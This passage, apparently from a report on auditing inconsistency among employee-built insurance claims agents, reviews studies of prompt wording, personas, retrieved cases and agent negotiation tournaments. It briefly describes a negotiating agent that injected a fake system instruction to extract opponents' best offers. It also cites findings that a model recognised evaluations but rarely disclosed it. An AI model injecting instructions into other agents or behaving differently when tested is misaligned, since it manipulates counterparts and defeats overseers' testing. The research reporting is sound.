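The insurer can use facts known before the claims were assigned to check the randomisation, as Anderson and colleagues did with types of crime. These facts also reduce the effect of luck on the comparison. For example, comparing payments as a percentage of the contractor's quote largely removes the effect of the size of the loss. The Sentencing Commission used the guideline minimum in a similar way. The insurer shouldn't adjust for anything the agent decided, such as its rating of how severe the damage is, because an agent that rated everything as minor and then paid little would look normal.

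Even the quote may come to depend on the agent. Once local contractors learn that handler 31's agent accepts anything below $10,000, they will start quoting $9,900, much as prosecutors adjust their charges to the judge. If contractors find out who has the claim before they quote, the insurer should compare payments in dollars as well, because the percentages would hide the inflated quotes.

Comparisons fail when handlers choose their own cases. If Handler 22 takes all the coastal storm claims, the handler's agent will have a high average payout whether or not it is generous. Adjusting for location helps, but the handler may also have chosen claims for reasons that aren't in the log, such as a worrying photograph. The same problem arises if files are assigned at random but handlers use their agents only on the easy ones. The insurer should then compare all the claims sent to each handler,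 including those on which the agent wasn't used. This measures the handler and agent together. To measure the agent alone, the insurer has to run it on every file before the handler looks at the file.

Overrides can hide an agent's errors. Suppose that handler 12's agent recommends $2,000 too much on average and the handler always subtracts the excess. The final payments look fine, so the insurer won't learn that the agent is wrong until a colleague covers for the handler and approves every recommendation unchanged. The insurer needs to log both the recommendation and the final payment to separate the agent's errors from the handler's corrections and to know what customers received. It particularly needs the first recommendation, because a handler who dislikes a figure may run the agent again until a better one appears.

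Random routing takes many claims to detect small differences. When two agents each judge 100 different claims, the difference between their averages has a sampling error of about $1,400. If both judged the same 100 claims, the differences between claims would cancel out, and the error would be about $500, assuming the noise variance of 13 from the earlier three-agent example. The advantage of random routing is that it measures what happens to real customers after handlers have approved, changed or ignored their agents' recommendations.

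## Experiments that vary the instructions given to one model

Random routing can show that two agents treat similar claims differently, but not which part of the agents causes the difference. To find out, researchers keep the cases fixed and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions, the personality in the prompt or the past cases in the agent's files. They also need to know how much the answers vary when they change nothing.

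### Why one agent can give two answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how this makes agents unpredictable. The model calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random:

probability of a token = e^(its score / *T*) ÷ the sum of e^(score / *T*) over all tokens

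*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "approve" with a score of 2 and "deny" with a score of 1. The agent approves 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the scores themselves can change. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can affect how the computer rounds its numbers. The provider may also send the request to different hardware or update the model. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can decide the answer when "approve" and "deny" are nearly tied. Larger differences also occur. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o 100 times to choose between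 the same two business models. The probability of choosing the first ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range was just as wide at temperature 0.

An agent makes many such draws in a row, and an early one can change which search it runs and so what goes into its next prompt. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer who wants a refund. On one run the agent asks a clarifying question, on another it checks the account first, and on a third it recommends passing the case to a person. Handler 12's agent might search its price list for "oak" on one run and "hardwood" on the next, find different prices and recommend different payments.

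If the agent's memory or the price list changes between runs, the second run isn't a true repeat. An insurer that wants to measure occasion noise therefore has to freeze the memory, files and search results.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured run-to-run variation in two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each model compared the same two good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. The medians were only 4% and 6%, so a few close comparisons accounted for much of the average. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, which may have caused some of the changes. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

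### Consistency and accuracy in financial agents

An agent that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested seven models on three jobs: sorting alerts about suspicious transactions, checking proposed trades against investment limits, and dealing with errors in financial data. Each job had 50 cases with reference answers, and the models made 4,705 runs in all at temperature 0. These are the results for four of the models on the alerts, which an agent could escalate, dismiss or investigate:

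| Model | Alerts with the same decision on every run | Alerts with the same tool calls on every run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52% |

Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, was perfectly consistent but usually wrong. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the 50 alerts, although that was the right answer for only 10. An agent that dismissed every alert would have done better, with 25 right. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate but changed its decision on more than a quarter of the alerts. It also often reached the same decision through different searches, so an auditor who replays one of its cases may not see the searches that led to the original decision.

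Across 21 combinations of model and job, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31. An earlier version of the paper had reported a correlation of 0.45 between consistency and how well decisions matched the retrieved evidence, but that figure relied on reconstructed data. The new result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship, because it is based on only 21 combinations. The models also had three to eight runs per alert, and more runs give an agent more chances to contradict itself. Still, the Qwen2.5 7B results alone show that an insurer can't substitute repeatability for checking accuracy.

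### How much the wording matters

Messing had three judging models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) decide whether chatbot responses were safe. The test used 141 items, each a request to a chatbot and the chatbot's response. Each model judged every item eight times under each combination of five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgments.

Disagreement between the judging models about particular items was the largest source of variance, at 43.9%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. In a separate check with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, disagreement accounted for 60.6% of the variance, so weak judges don't explain it.

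If a company's agents all shared one base model, this 44% would not show up as disagreement between them, because the model's tendency on each borderline item would look like a real difference between the items.

Messing treats the figure for wording as a minimum. One of the five wordings was the benchmark's original instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other four as paraphrases. Instructions from five different people would probably have differed more.

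In a separate test, Messing examined whether models are more often wrong on items where their answers are unstable. Three models judged which country each of 50 AI responses about state institutions favoured, under 45 combinations of wording, model and temperature. Messing compared their answers with the majority vote of nine people. The more an item's answers varied, the less accurate they were, with a correlation of −0.68.

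This link is partly arithmetic, because when the answers to an item differ, some must be wrong. Messing's result is compatible with Khatchadourian's, because Messing compared items and Khatchadourian compared agents. An insurer can use disagreement to choose which claims to review, but not which agent to trust.

Camuffo and colleagues found much larger effects of wording. They asked a model to take an investor's point of view and say which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The model answered 20 times for each of five wordings with the same intended meaning. Results for a version with rearranged clauses differed from those for the other wordings by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only 3 points, which could be chance.

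Changing the role in the prompt from a founder to an environmental activist shifted the answers by 85 points. An activist and a founder may reasonably see a business differently, so this shift isn't purely an effect of wording. More worryingly, adding the sentence "Elon Musk backs this model" shifted the answers by 13 points compared with adding the same sentence about an unknown person. All these figures come from a single pair of business models, so they aren't enough to estimate how large such effects usually are.

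In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, twelve models answered ten versions of a request for uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times each. Differences between the prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the models produced. Some prompts contained minor changes, such as spelling mistakes. Others told the model to act as a highly creative person or to avoid obvious ideas, which should affect originality more than quantity.

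The three experiments measured different things:

| Study | Cases and models | Differences between the prompts | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | 141 items, 3 models | Paraphrases of one instruction | Under 5% of variance |
| Camuffo and colleagues | One pair of business models | Rewordings with the same intended meaning | Rearranged version 8 to 28 points from the others |
| *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* | One creative task, 12 models | Different strategies and minor edits | 36% of variance in originality, 4% in number of ideas |

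The share of variance due to wording, like the share due to judges in sentencing, depends on what else varies in the test. Suppose rewording an agent's instructions makes its payments vary with a standard deviation of $2,000, which is a variance of 4 when payments are measured in thousands of dollars. If the test claims range from broken windows to house fires and everything else contributes a variance of 96, wording accounts for 4% of the total. If the insurer tests only similar claims and everything else contributes 7, wording accounts for 36%, even though its effect on customers is the same.

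A small share of the variance can also mean a large difference in percentage points. If agents approve half of all claims, the variance of a yes-or-no decision is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If wording accounts for 4 per cent of that, the variance between wordings is 0.01, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the approval rate. Two wordings picked at random would then differ by about 11 points on average, which is within the range Camuffo and colleagues found.

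The percentages also depend on the statistical scale. When Messing analysed the same safety judgments on a scale based on the odds of a "safe" answer instead of its probability, the share due to judges' disagreement about items rose from 44% to 87%. An insurer therefore can't apply a percentage from any of these studies to its own agents.

### Surgical decisions under different personas

Builders often give their agents a personality as well as instructions. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, tested how personality affects decisions about surgery. They simulated a hospital department of seven agents, which discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. One agent chaired the discussion and made the decision. The reports on each patient were the same in every run. Only the prompts for the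 chair and its deputy changed, and both of these agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Chair's persona | Runs that chose to operate now | Cases where all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The three runs agreed much more often for the autocratic and avoidant chairs than for the chair without a persona, mainly because those two chairs made nearly the same decision for every patient. The last column shows how often three runs would agree if each drew its decision at random in the same proportions, regardless of the patient. Neither persona made the chair more consistent after correction for this chance agreement.

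If one builder wrote the autocratic persona and another wrote the avoidant one, each would see agreement between runs of their own agent rise from 50% to 85% and might conclude that the agent had improved. But the two agents would disagree with each other about whether to operate now in at least nine out of ten comparisons.

Some of this effect comes from following direct instructions, because the autocratic prompt told the chair to decide quickly and the avoidant prompt told it to prefer not operating. When Bai and colleagues left out such rules and described only personality traits, the autocratic chair chose to operate now in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%. The personas mostly changed the timing of surgery, since even the avoidant chair planned it in 88% of runs, usually after more tests. The experiment had no reference answers, so it doesn't show which chair was best for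 the patients.

The result also held when Bai and colleagues replaced the model behind the chair and deputy with GPT-5.6 Terra on ten of the cases. The replacement changed the share of immediate operations by 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the persona, much less than the difference between personas.

### Past cases in a refund agent's files

Reference files can also change decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models refund, warranty and insurance requests under nine policies simplified from those of real companies and agencies. They placed three closely similar past cases next to each request.

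In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs when it saw no past cases. Yao and colleagues then added records of three weaker complaints, such as a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. The model approved the hot water refund in none of six runs when the records showed that the company had denied these complaints, and in all six when they showed that the company had approved them.

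They ran similar tests on 65 requests and seven models. This table shows how many percentage points the approval rate changed:

| Model | Past decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | Weak past cases replaced by strong ones, with no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (could be chance) | −19.0 |
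| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (could be chance) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (could be chance) | −27.2 |

The smaller models tended to follow past decisions, and the largest Claude and GPT models did not. But the facts of the past cases affected all seven models. Strong past cases made approval less likely, because having ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience compared with having no running water at all. A better base model would remove the tendency to follow past decisions, but the facts of past cases would still affect its decisions.

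When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should follow the written criteria, the effect of the past decisions fell only from 39 to 22 points. Adding past cases that had been decided correctly still reduced Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with human reviewers by about 20 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by about 15.

An insurer should expect smaller effects than these on ordinary claims, because Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek was undecided and wrote past cases that closely resembled them. When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, their recorded decisions had a much smaller effect, about 6 points, which could be chance. Still, two handlers with identical instructions could get different answers on a borderline claim because they uploaded different old claims.

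### Questions with clear answers

On questions with a clear right answer, the prompt matters much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two percentage points whether they had no special instructions, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. The strongest models answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a prompt to change the results. Most claims under a policy that pays a fixed sum probably also have a clear right answer, unlike claims that depend on a "reasonable cost" clause.

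Newer or larger models also tend to be less affected by surface changes to the text they judge. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal language and other such changes to the text. A single type of change altered about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, whereas one type altered 12% of a Llama model's.

### Variation that comes from the test

An apparent effect of wording can also come from a mistake in the experiment. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in names that suggested the applicant's race and sex. In the hiring test, they also reworded the instructions in two ways to see whether this changed how the models treated Black and white applicants.

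When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two groups of names on the same applications, the effects of the two rewordings on the difference in scores were −0.01 and −0.02 points on a five-point scale, and both could be due to chance. An earlier comparison had put Black applicants 0.32 points lower, but in its reworded tests the Black names had appeared on weaker applications. This doesn't show that wording has no effect on hiring decisions, because a new wording could raise or lower everyone's score equally without changing the difference between groups.

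The format of the answer can also create differences. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether one business model was better than another. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" to a yes-or-no question, but leaned towards "yes" when it could use a five-point scale or give a probability. If handler 9's agent gives a yes-or-no answer and handler 16's gives a score, some of their disagreement may come from the format.

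Scoring tools cause similar problems when the agents' output is text. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 AI answers about 20 brands in eight languages. A separate program scored each answer as positive, neutral or negative. Question language accounted for 26% of the variance in the scores, which might suggest that AI systems describe the same company quite differently in different languages.

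When Żatuchin left out the English answers, the language share fell to 5%. English made up an eighth of the answers but 88% of the negative scores. Of the eight languages, only English was in the data used to train the program to recognise sentiment, and that data consisted of tweets, not long descriptions of companies. The program may have been better at detecting criticism in English, or the English answers may have been more critical. Żatuchin's data can't separate the two explanations, because no people rated the answers.

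This problem affects an insurer that uses a language model to rate its agents' letters to customers, but not one that compares payments in dollars. If handler 31's letters score lower than the other agents' letters, the insurer should not blame handler 31's instructions until people have rated a sample of letters from several agents without knowing which agent wrote each.

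## Experiments in which people write their own agents' instructions

Messing's paraphrases all described one task in nearly the same way, because researchers wanted to isolate the effect of wording. Handlers who build their own agents will differ in what they think to mention as well as in how they word it. In the experiments closest to their situation, many people write instructions for one shared model, and researchers compare how the agents perform. The main ones involve bargaining, which differs from settling claims in important ways.

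### A used car and $4,000

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked participants to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both sides better off than no deal, so the agents were bargaining over how to split $4,000.

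Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. The instructions had to work in different situations, so naming a good price wasn't enough. Participants saw good and bad examples, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was the average amount their two agents won, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents took half of the $4,000 in each role would earn $2.

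This bonus gave everybody the same goal. Participants' feelings about Camrys gave them no reason to want different prices, so differences in taste couldn't justify differences in results. The forty claims handlers are in a similar position, since they are all supposed to apply the same policy.

The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic differences in negotiation outcomes that depended on who had written the agents' instructions. The builder's identity mattered as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more. The null hypothesis was that the model's randomness caused all the variation in outcomes. To test it, the researchers had each agent negotiate with many counterparts. If randomness were the only cause, good and bad luck would mostly average out, and the agents' average outcomes would be close together.

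Meeting many counterparts also separates an agent's ability from its opponent's. Suppose two sellers' agents and two buyers' agents reach these average prices:

| | Buyer's agent X | Buyer's agent Y | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent P | $19,000 | $20,000 | $19,500 |
| Seller's agent Q | $20,000 | $21,000 | $20,500 |

Agent Q gets $1,000 more than agent P from either buyer. But if P had met only Y, and Q had met only X, both would have sold the car for $20,000 and looked equally good.

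Participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, according to Imas and colleagues' slides, while the text of their instructions explained 63%. To get the second figure, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The slides don't say whether these are shares of the variation in single negotiations or in agents' averages, which luck affects less. The 63% is also uncertain because an embedding can contain hundreds of numbers, enough to match some of the results by chance unless researchers check the match on instructions they had set aside.

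If both figures describe the same variation, the gap between them means that most of what the instructions explain is unrelated to the traits the researchers measured. An insurer couldn't predict how generous handler 12's agent will be from handler 12's age and personality, and would have to test the agent instead.

Participants' gender and personality did help to predict the results, although the agents had no access to these traits. The effects were sometimes the opposite of those seen in negotiations between people. Imas and colleagues also found that participants varied in "machine fluency", their term for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal effectively. The participants had a clear goal, examples, unlimited practice and a cash incentive, and their agents still performed differently. This suggests that an insurer may not be able to make its agents consistent just by explaining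 its settlement policy more clearly.

Imas and colleagues explain this with the economics of delegation. Someone who hires an agent, human or not, can't write a contract that covers every eventuality. The prompt is an incomplete contract of this kind, and the model fills the gaps in ways the builder may not expect. They call this danger "specification hazard". For example, Handler 7's five-year rule leaves open whether to deduct for wear on a floor that the owner sanded and resealed last year, so the model has to decide.

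Other participants negotiated the same sale themselves, in real time. The agents' results varied at least as much as theirs did. One possible reason is that a person who opens too aggressively can soften partway through, whereas an agent with overly aggressive instructions will repeat the mistake in every negotiation. The comparison is imperfect because each person played only one role and the agents' results also include the model's randomness. Still, it counts against the idea that delegating to one shared model automatically makes results more uniform. Imas and colleagues also tried better models, which made little difference.

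### A tournament with 197 agents

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, a contest in which Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at a low temperature.

In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Every agent met every other agent in its round twice in each scenario, once in each role, so none could do well just by drawing easy opponents. The contest had 180,098 negotiations. Earlier accounts gave a total of about 120,000, which roughly matches the final alone.

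The simplest result is how often each agent reached a deal:

| Negotiation | Average deal rate | Lowest agent | Highest agent | Standard deviation between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (preliminary round) | 75% | 9% | 96% | 15 points |
| Chair | 68% | 40% | 86% | 9 points |
| Job offer | 69% | 44% | 84% | 7 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | 39% | 87% | 10 points |

Luck accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the agents' deal rates. If every agent had the same 68% chance of selling or buying the chair, their deal rates over 392 negotiations each would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, but the actual figure was 9. The rest of the variance came from the instructions, since the model, the item and the set of opponents were practically the same for everyone.

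Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the rankings of the top agents became stable only after about 200 negotiations each. That many were needed because luck alone would give the agents' deal rates a standard deviation of about 10 points after 20 negotiations, more than the real differences between them. After 200, it would be about 3 points. A builder who tries an agent on a dozen cases will learn whether it works at all, but not whether it is better than a colleague's.

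Agents' scores in one kind of negotiation only moderately predicted their scores in another. The job offer and the rental contract both involved several issues, and agents earned points for the terms they got. Across agents, average scores had a standard deviation of 93 points for the job and 208 for the rental. When the two scores are averaged for each agent, the standard deviation is 134. It would have been 114 if the two scores were uncorrelated and 151 if they were perfectly correlated. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, or slightly more after allowing for the chance variation left in each score. The instructions therefore created pattern noise as well as level noise. In the insurer's case, an agent that prices floors well could still price roofs poorly.

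Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and agents with more dominant instructions won more in the deals they reached. MIT Sloan describes one agent, "The Art of the Deal", that was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, and it won little. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to extract as much value as it could, and it did well both at reaching deals and at winning value.

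The agent that won the most value for itself, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. This trick would hardly work on a person. The agent's builder worked for a company that sells AI negotiation tools, which suggests that the builder benefited from knowing how models work as well as how to bargain.

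Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, instructions became less warm and more dominant after the first results. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants had assumed a ruthless agent would do best. They were partly right, because dominance helped once a deal was in reach. The contest didn't prove that adding warmth to an agent improves it, since people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

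### When the model matters more than the instructions

Two experiments at the AI company Anthropic found that instructions had much weaker effects. In *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. Some employees asked for friendly tactics, and others told their agents to negotiate hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, on its price once the researchers allowed for the asking price, or on what buyers paid.

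The choice of model had a clearer effect. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. Employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, since they rated their deals about as fair as other employees rated theirs. Similarly, handler 7 can't tell from one payment that the agent is strict.

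Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed with a market in which employees' agents exchanged books. The researchers re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

These results don't contradict the other two experiments as much as they seem to. In Project Deal, employees didn't write the prompts. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes, and their answers shaped a prompt that Anthropic set up. This probably removed much of the difference in how well people instruct an agent. Project Deal also tested only one feature, aggressiveness, in a group so small that a modest effect could have been missed. In Project Swap, the researchers supplied the instructions they varied.

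The asking prices people gave in their interviews may have mattered a great deal. Aggressive sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more, and almost all of that gap was associated with their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. These sellers may have owned better things. But people also choose their asking prices, just as handler 31 set a $10,000 limit, and that number can affect the outcome more than a paragraph about tone.

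When all of a company's agents use one model, most of the lasting disagreement between them will come from their instructions, whether that effect is large or small. How it compares with the effect of model choice does not matter for such a company.

### Delegation can also make choices more alike

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, found that delegating choices to agents made people's choices more alike, which seems to be the opposite of what Imas and colleagues found. They measured the distinctiveness of a person's choices by how unpopular the chosen items were with everyone else. They tested a generic agent with no information about the person and a personalised one with a description of them.

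In their first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, for 1,000 users. The comparison was a random pick from the same pairs. In the second, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and agents chose the same number for them. This table shows how much the agents changed the distinctiveness of the choices, in standard deviations:

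| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Films, books and podcasts | −2.20 | +0.74 |

The generic agent made choices more conventional in both studies. The effect was probably smaller for Facebook pages because the agent could pick only things the user had already chosen. Personalisation reduced the effect in the first study and reversed it in the second, where the personalised agents made more unusual choices than the people themselves. They also chose from a narrower range of topics than the generic agents did, apparently because they exaggerated people's known interests.

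Both sets of results can be true because the builders supplied very different amounts of text. Sharing a model makes agents more alike, but their builders' instructions reduce that similarity. No participant in Matz and colleagues' studies wrote instructions. The generic agent was the same for everyone, so it tended to recommend the same popular films. Even the personalised agents had a standard prompt, plus a profile that the researchers generated from the person's data. In the car experiment, by contrast, every participant wrote a strategy from scratch.

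The human comparison groups also differed. People have different tastes in films, so their own choices vary widely and an agent can easily make them more alike. In the car sale, everyone wanted the same thing, so the agents could only reduce differences in bargaining.

An insurer's forty agents might all undervalue oak floors because their base model does, but still recommend payments ranging from $6,000 to $9,000.

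### From bargaining to claims

When two agents negotiate, one may affect the price far more than the other. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), fifteen agents played 1,049 games in which one agent held some money and the other asked for it. The holder's identity explained about half the variance in the amount transferred, and the asker's explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Every holder had instructions to keep as much as possible, which may have given it more influence. A builder's share of the variance in bargaining can't be applied to agents that recommend payments from claim files, because those agents have no opponent.

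Bargaining can also magnify small differences. If a seller's agent won't go below $20,050 and a buyer's agent won't go above $19,950, the $100 gap prevents a sale and costs each side about $2,000. A claims agent that is $100 too strict pays only $100 too little. The car and tournament results may therefore exaggerate how much agents that set payments would disagree. They may be a better guide to agents that decide whether to refer a claim to the fraud team, because a slight difference in strictness can change that decision completely.

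The tournament's findings about warmth probably don't transfer to claims decisions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, compared agents that wrote messages with agents that could only exchange numerical offers and accept or reject them. With messages, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement and the agents captured 95.4% of the available gains, before any deduction for delay. Without messages, the figures were 96.4% and 92.8%. Differences in behaviour between providers' models also persisted without messages. Handlers' instructions about tone may matter for letters to customers, but their rules and limits are more likely to affect payments.

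Contestants also had a reason to make their agents different, since an unusual tactic could beat opponents who weren't expecting it, but claims handlers aren't competing with each other. The tournament's organisers increased the builders' influence by telling the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation and follow only the builder's advice. An insurer would be more likely to add a shared set of company instructions, which should make its agents' decisions more alike.

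Other differences suggest that settlement agents would disagree more. The contestants had explicit scoring rules and could practise before they submitted. Handlers have no such score for a "reasonable cost" and may never find out what the right payment was. They can also have private goals, as when handler 31 decided that haggling with contractors wasn't worth the trouble. The car experiment deliberately excluded such goals. So it is unclear whether forty settlement agents would disagree more or less than the negotiating agents did.

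None of these experiments audited agents that employees had built to make the same kind of decision on their organisation's behalf, so that evidence is still missing. Participants built the agents in the car sale and the tournament, but those agents did not make decisions for an institution. The agents that handled refund requests in Yao and colleagues' experiment did make institutional decisions, but employees had not built them.

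## How to audit user-built agents and set a limit

There is no published audit of employee-built agents to copy, so the insurer has to adapt methods from two fields. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein set out the steps of a noise audit for people in an appendix to *Noise*, and The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises those steps. Researchers who test AI agents have worked out how to run one agent in many configurations and compare the results.

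| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. List every agent that makes the decision | Inventories are standard governance advice; grouping agents by decision is an adaptation |
| 2. Agree beforehand what difference is unacceptable | Noise audits of people |
| 3. Draw real past claims of each type | Studies of judges and pathologists; checking the agents' own files for the same claims is an adaptation |
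| 4. Run every agent on every claim several times, with tools and data frozen | Research on testing AI agents |
| 5. Divide the variance and report by type of claim | Both fields |
| 6. Swap components to find the cause | Research on testing AI agents; swapping them between colleagues' agents is an adaptation |
| 7. Enforce the limit | Mostly an adaptation |
| 8. Keep checking | Replaying an agent's own decisions is published practice; replaying them through other agents is an adaptation |

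### Before the audit

The list should include every agent whose output can become a settlement recommendation, whatever its builder called it. Searching the settlement system's logs is more reliable than asking forty people. The insurer should also record each agent's version and how many claims it handles. If three busy agents handle half the claims, customers' chances of inconsistent treatment depend heavily on those three, so the insurer should give those agents more weight in the results.

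A noise audit needs a team of people who know the decision well, a project manager and a senior sponsor. The Uncertainty Project advises this team to show the cases to senior managers before the test, ask for objections and get a commitment to accept the results. The team should also ask how much disagreement the managers expect and how much they would accept. The amount they would accept becomes the limit. They have to set it before they see the results, because managers who have already seen a figure of 24% can easily persuade themselves that 25% is acceptable.

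Suppose the insurer's managers agree on three limits for every type of claim:

- a noise index of 10%;
- a 1% chance that a second agent would reverse the decision to pay or reject a claim;
- a gap of $3,000 between the highest and lowest payments on any one claim.

No formula produces these numbers, but managers can base them on the cost of a wrong payment or on how much the handlers disagreed before they had agents. The claims adjusters in *Noise* differed by a median of 43%, so agents that differ by 20% would exceed the 10% limit but might still treat customers more consistently than people did.

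The published procedure keeps participants' answers anonymous. The insurer can't do this for its agents, because somebody has to know which ones to fix. The insurer should tell the handlers about the audit, but not which claims it includes.

### Choosing the claims

The Uncertainty Project considers the case materials the most important part, because nobody will trust the results if the cases don't resemble real work. The insurer can use 300 recently closed claims, 75 drawn at random from each of four types.

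Before using a closed file, the auditors have to remove everything that arrived after the first recommendation, such as the final payment, the invoice and any complaint. They can keep this material to help set reference answers. They also have to search the agents' memories and reference files for the same claims. If handler 12 once uploaded the oak-floor settlement as an example, handler 12's agent could copy the answer, so the auditors should drop that claim for every agent.

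Real files also look less like a test, which matters because language models often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the think tank IAPS, reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Auditors who read the agents' explanations for signs of suspicion would therefore miss most cases. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that if a model recognises a test and acts on it, the results could fail to predict its behaviour in real use. To check how realistic its tests were, the institute took tasks its staff had given to a coding agent and ran summaries of them through its test software.

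Most of this research concerns safety tests, and it is unclear whether suspicion would change an insurance payment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that writing that they are in a test has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. Still, the insurer already has real files, so it has no need to reveal the test by inventing a homeowner with a loss of exactly $10,000. It can also compare an agent's original recommendation on a claim with its answers in the audit. If the answers consistently differ from the recommendation and the agent hasn't changed since, the test conditions are probably affecting its answers.

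### Running the agents

The auditors should copy each agent with its instructions, files, memory and settings, and start every run from that copy. They also have to freeze the price databases and policy documents. A snapshot of a whole database works better than a recording of earlier search results, because the recording may lack results for an agent that searches for "hardwood" instead of "oak". Tools that release payments or send letters should connect to a dummy system, because forty agents with five runs each could otherwise pay the same homeowner 200 times.

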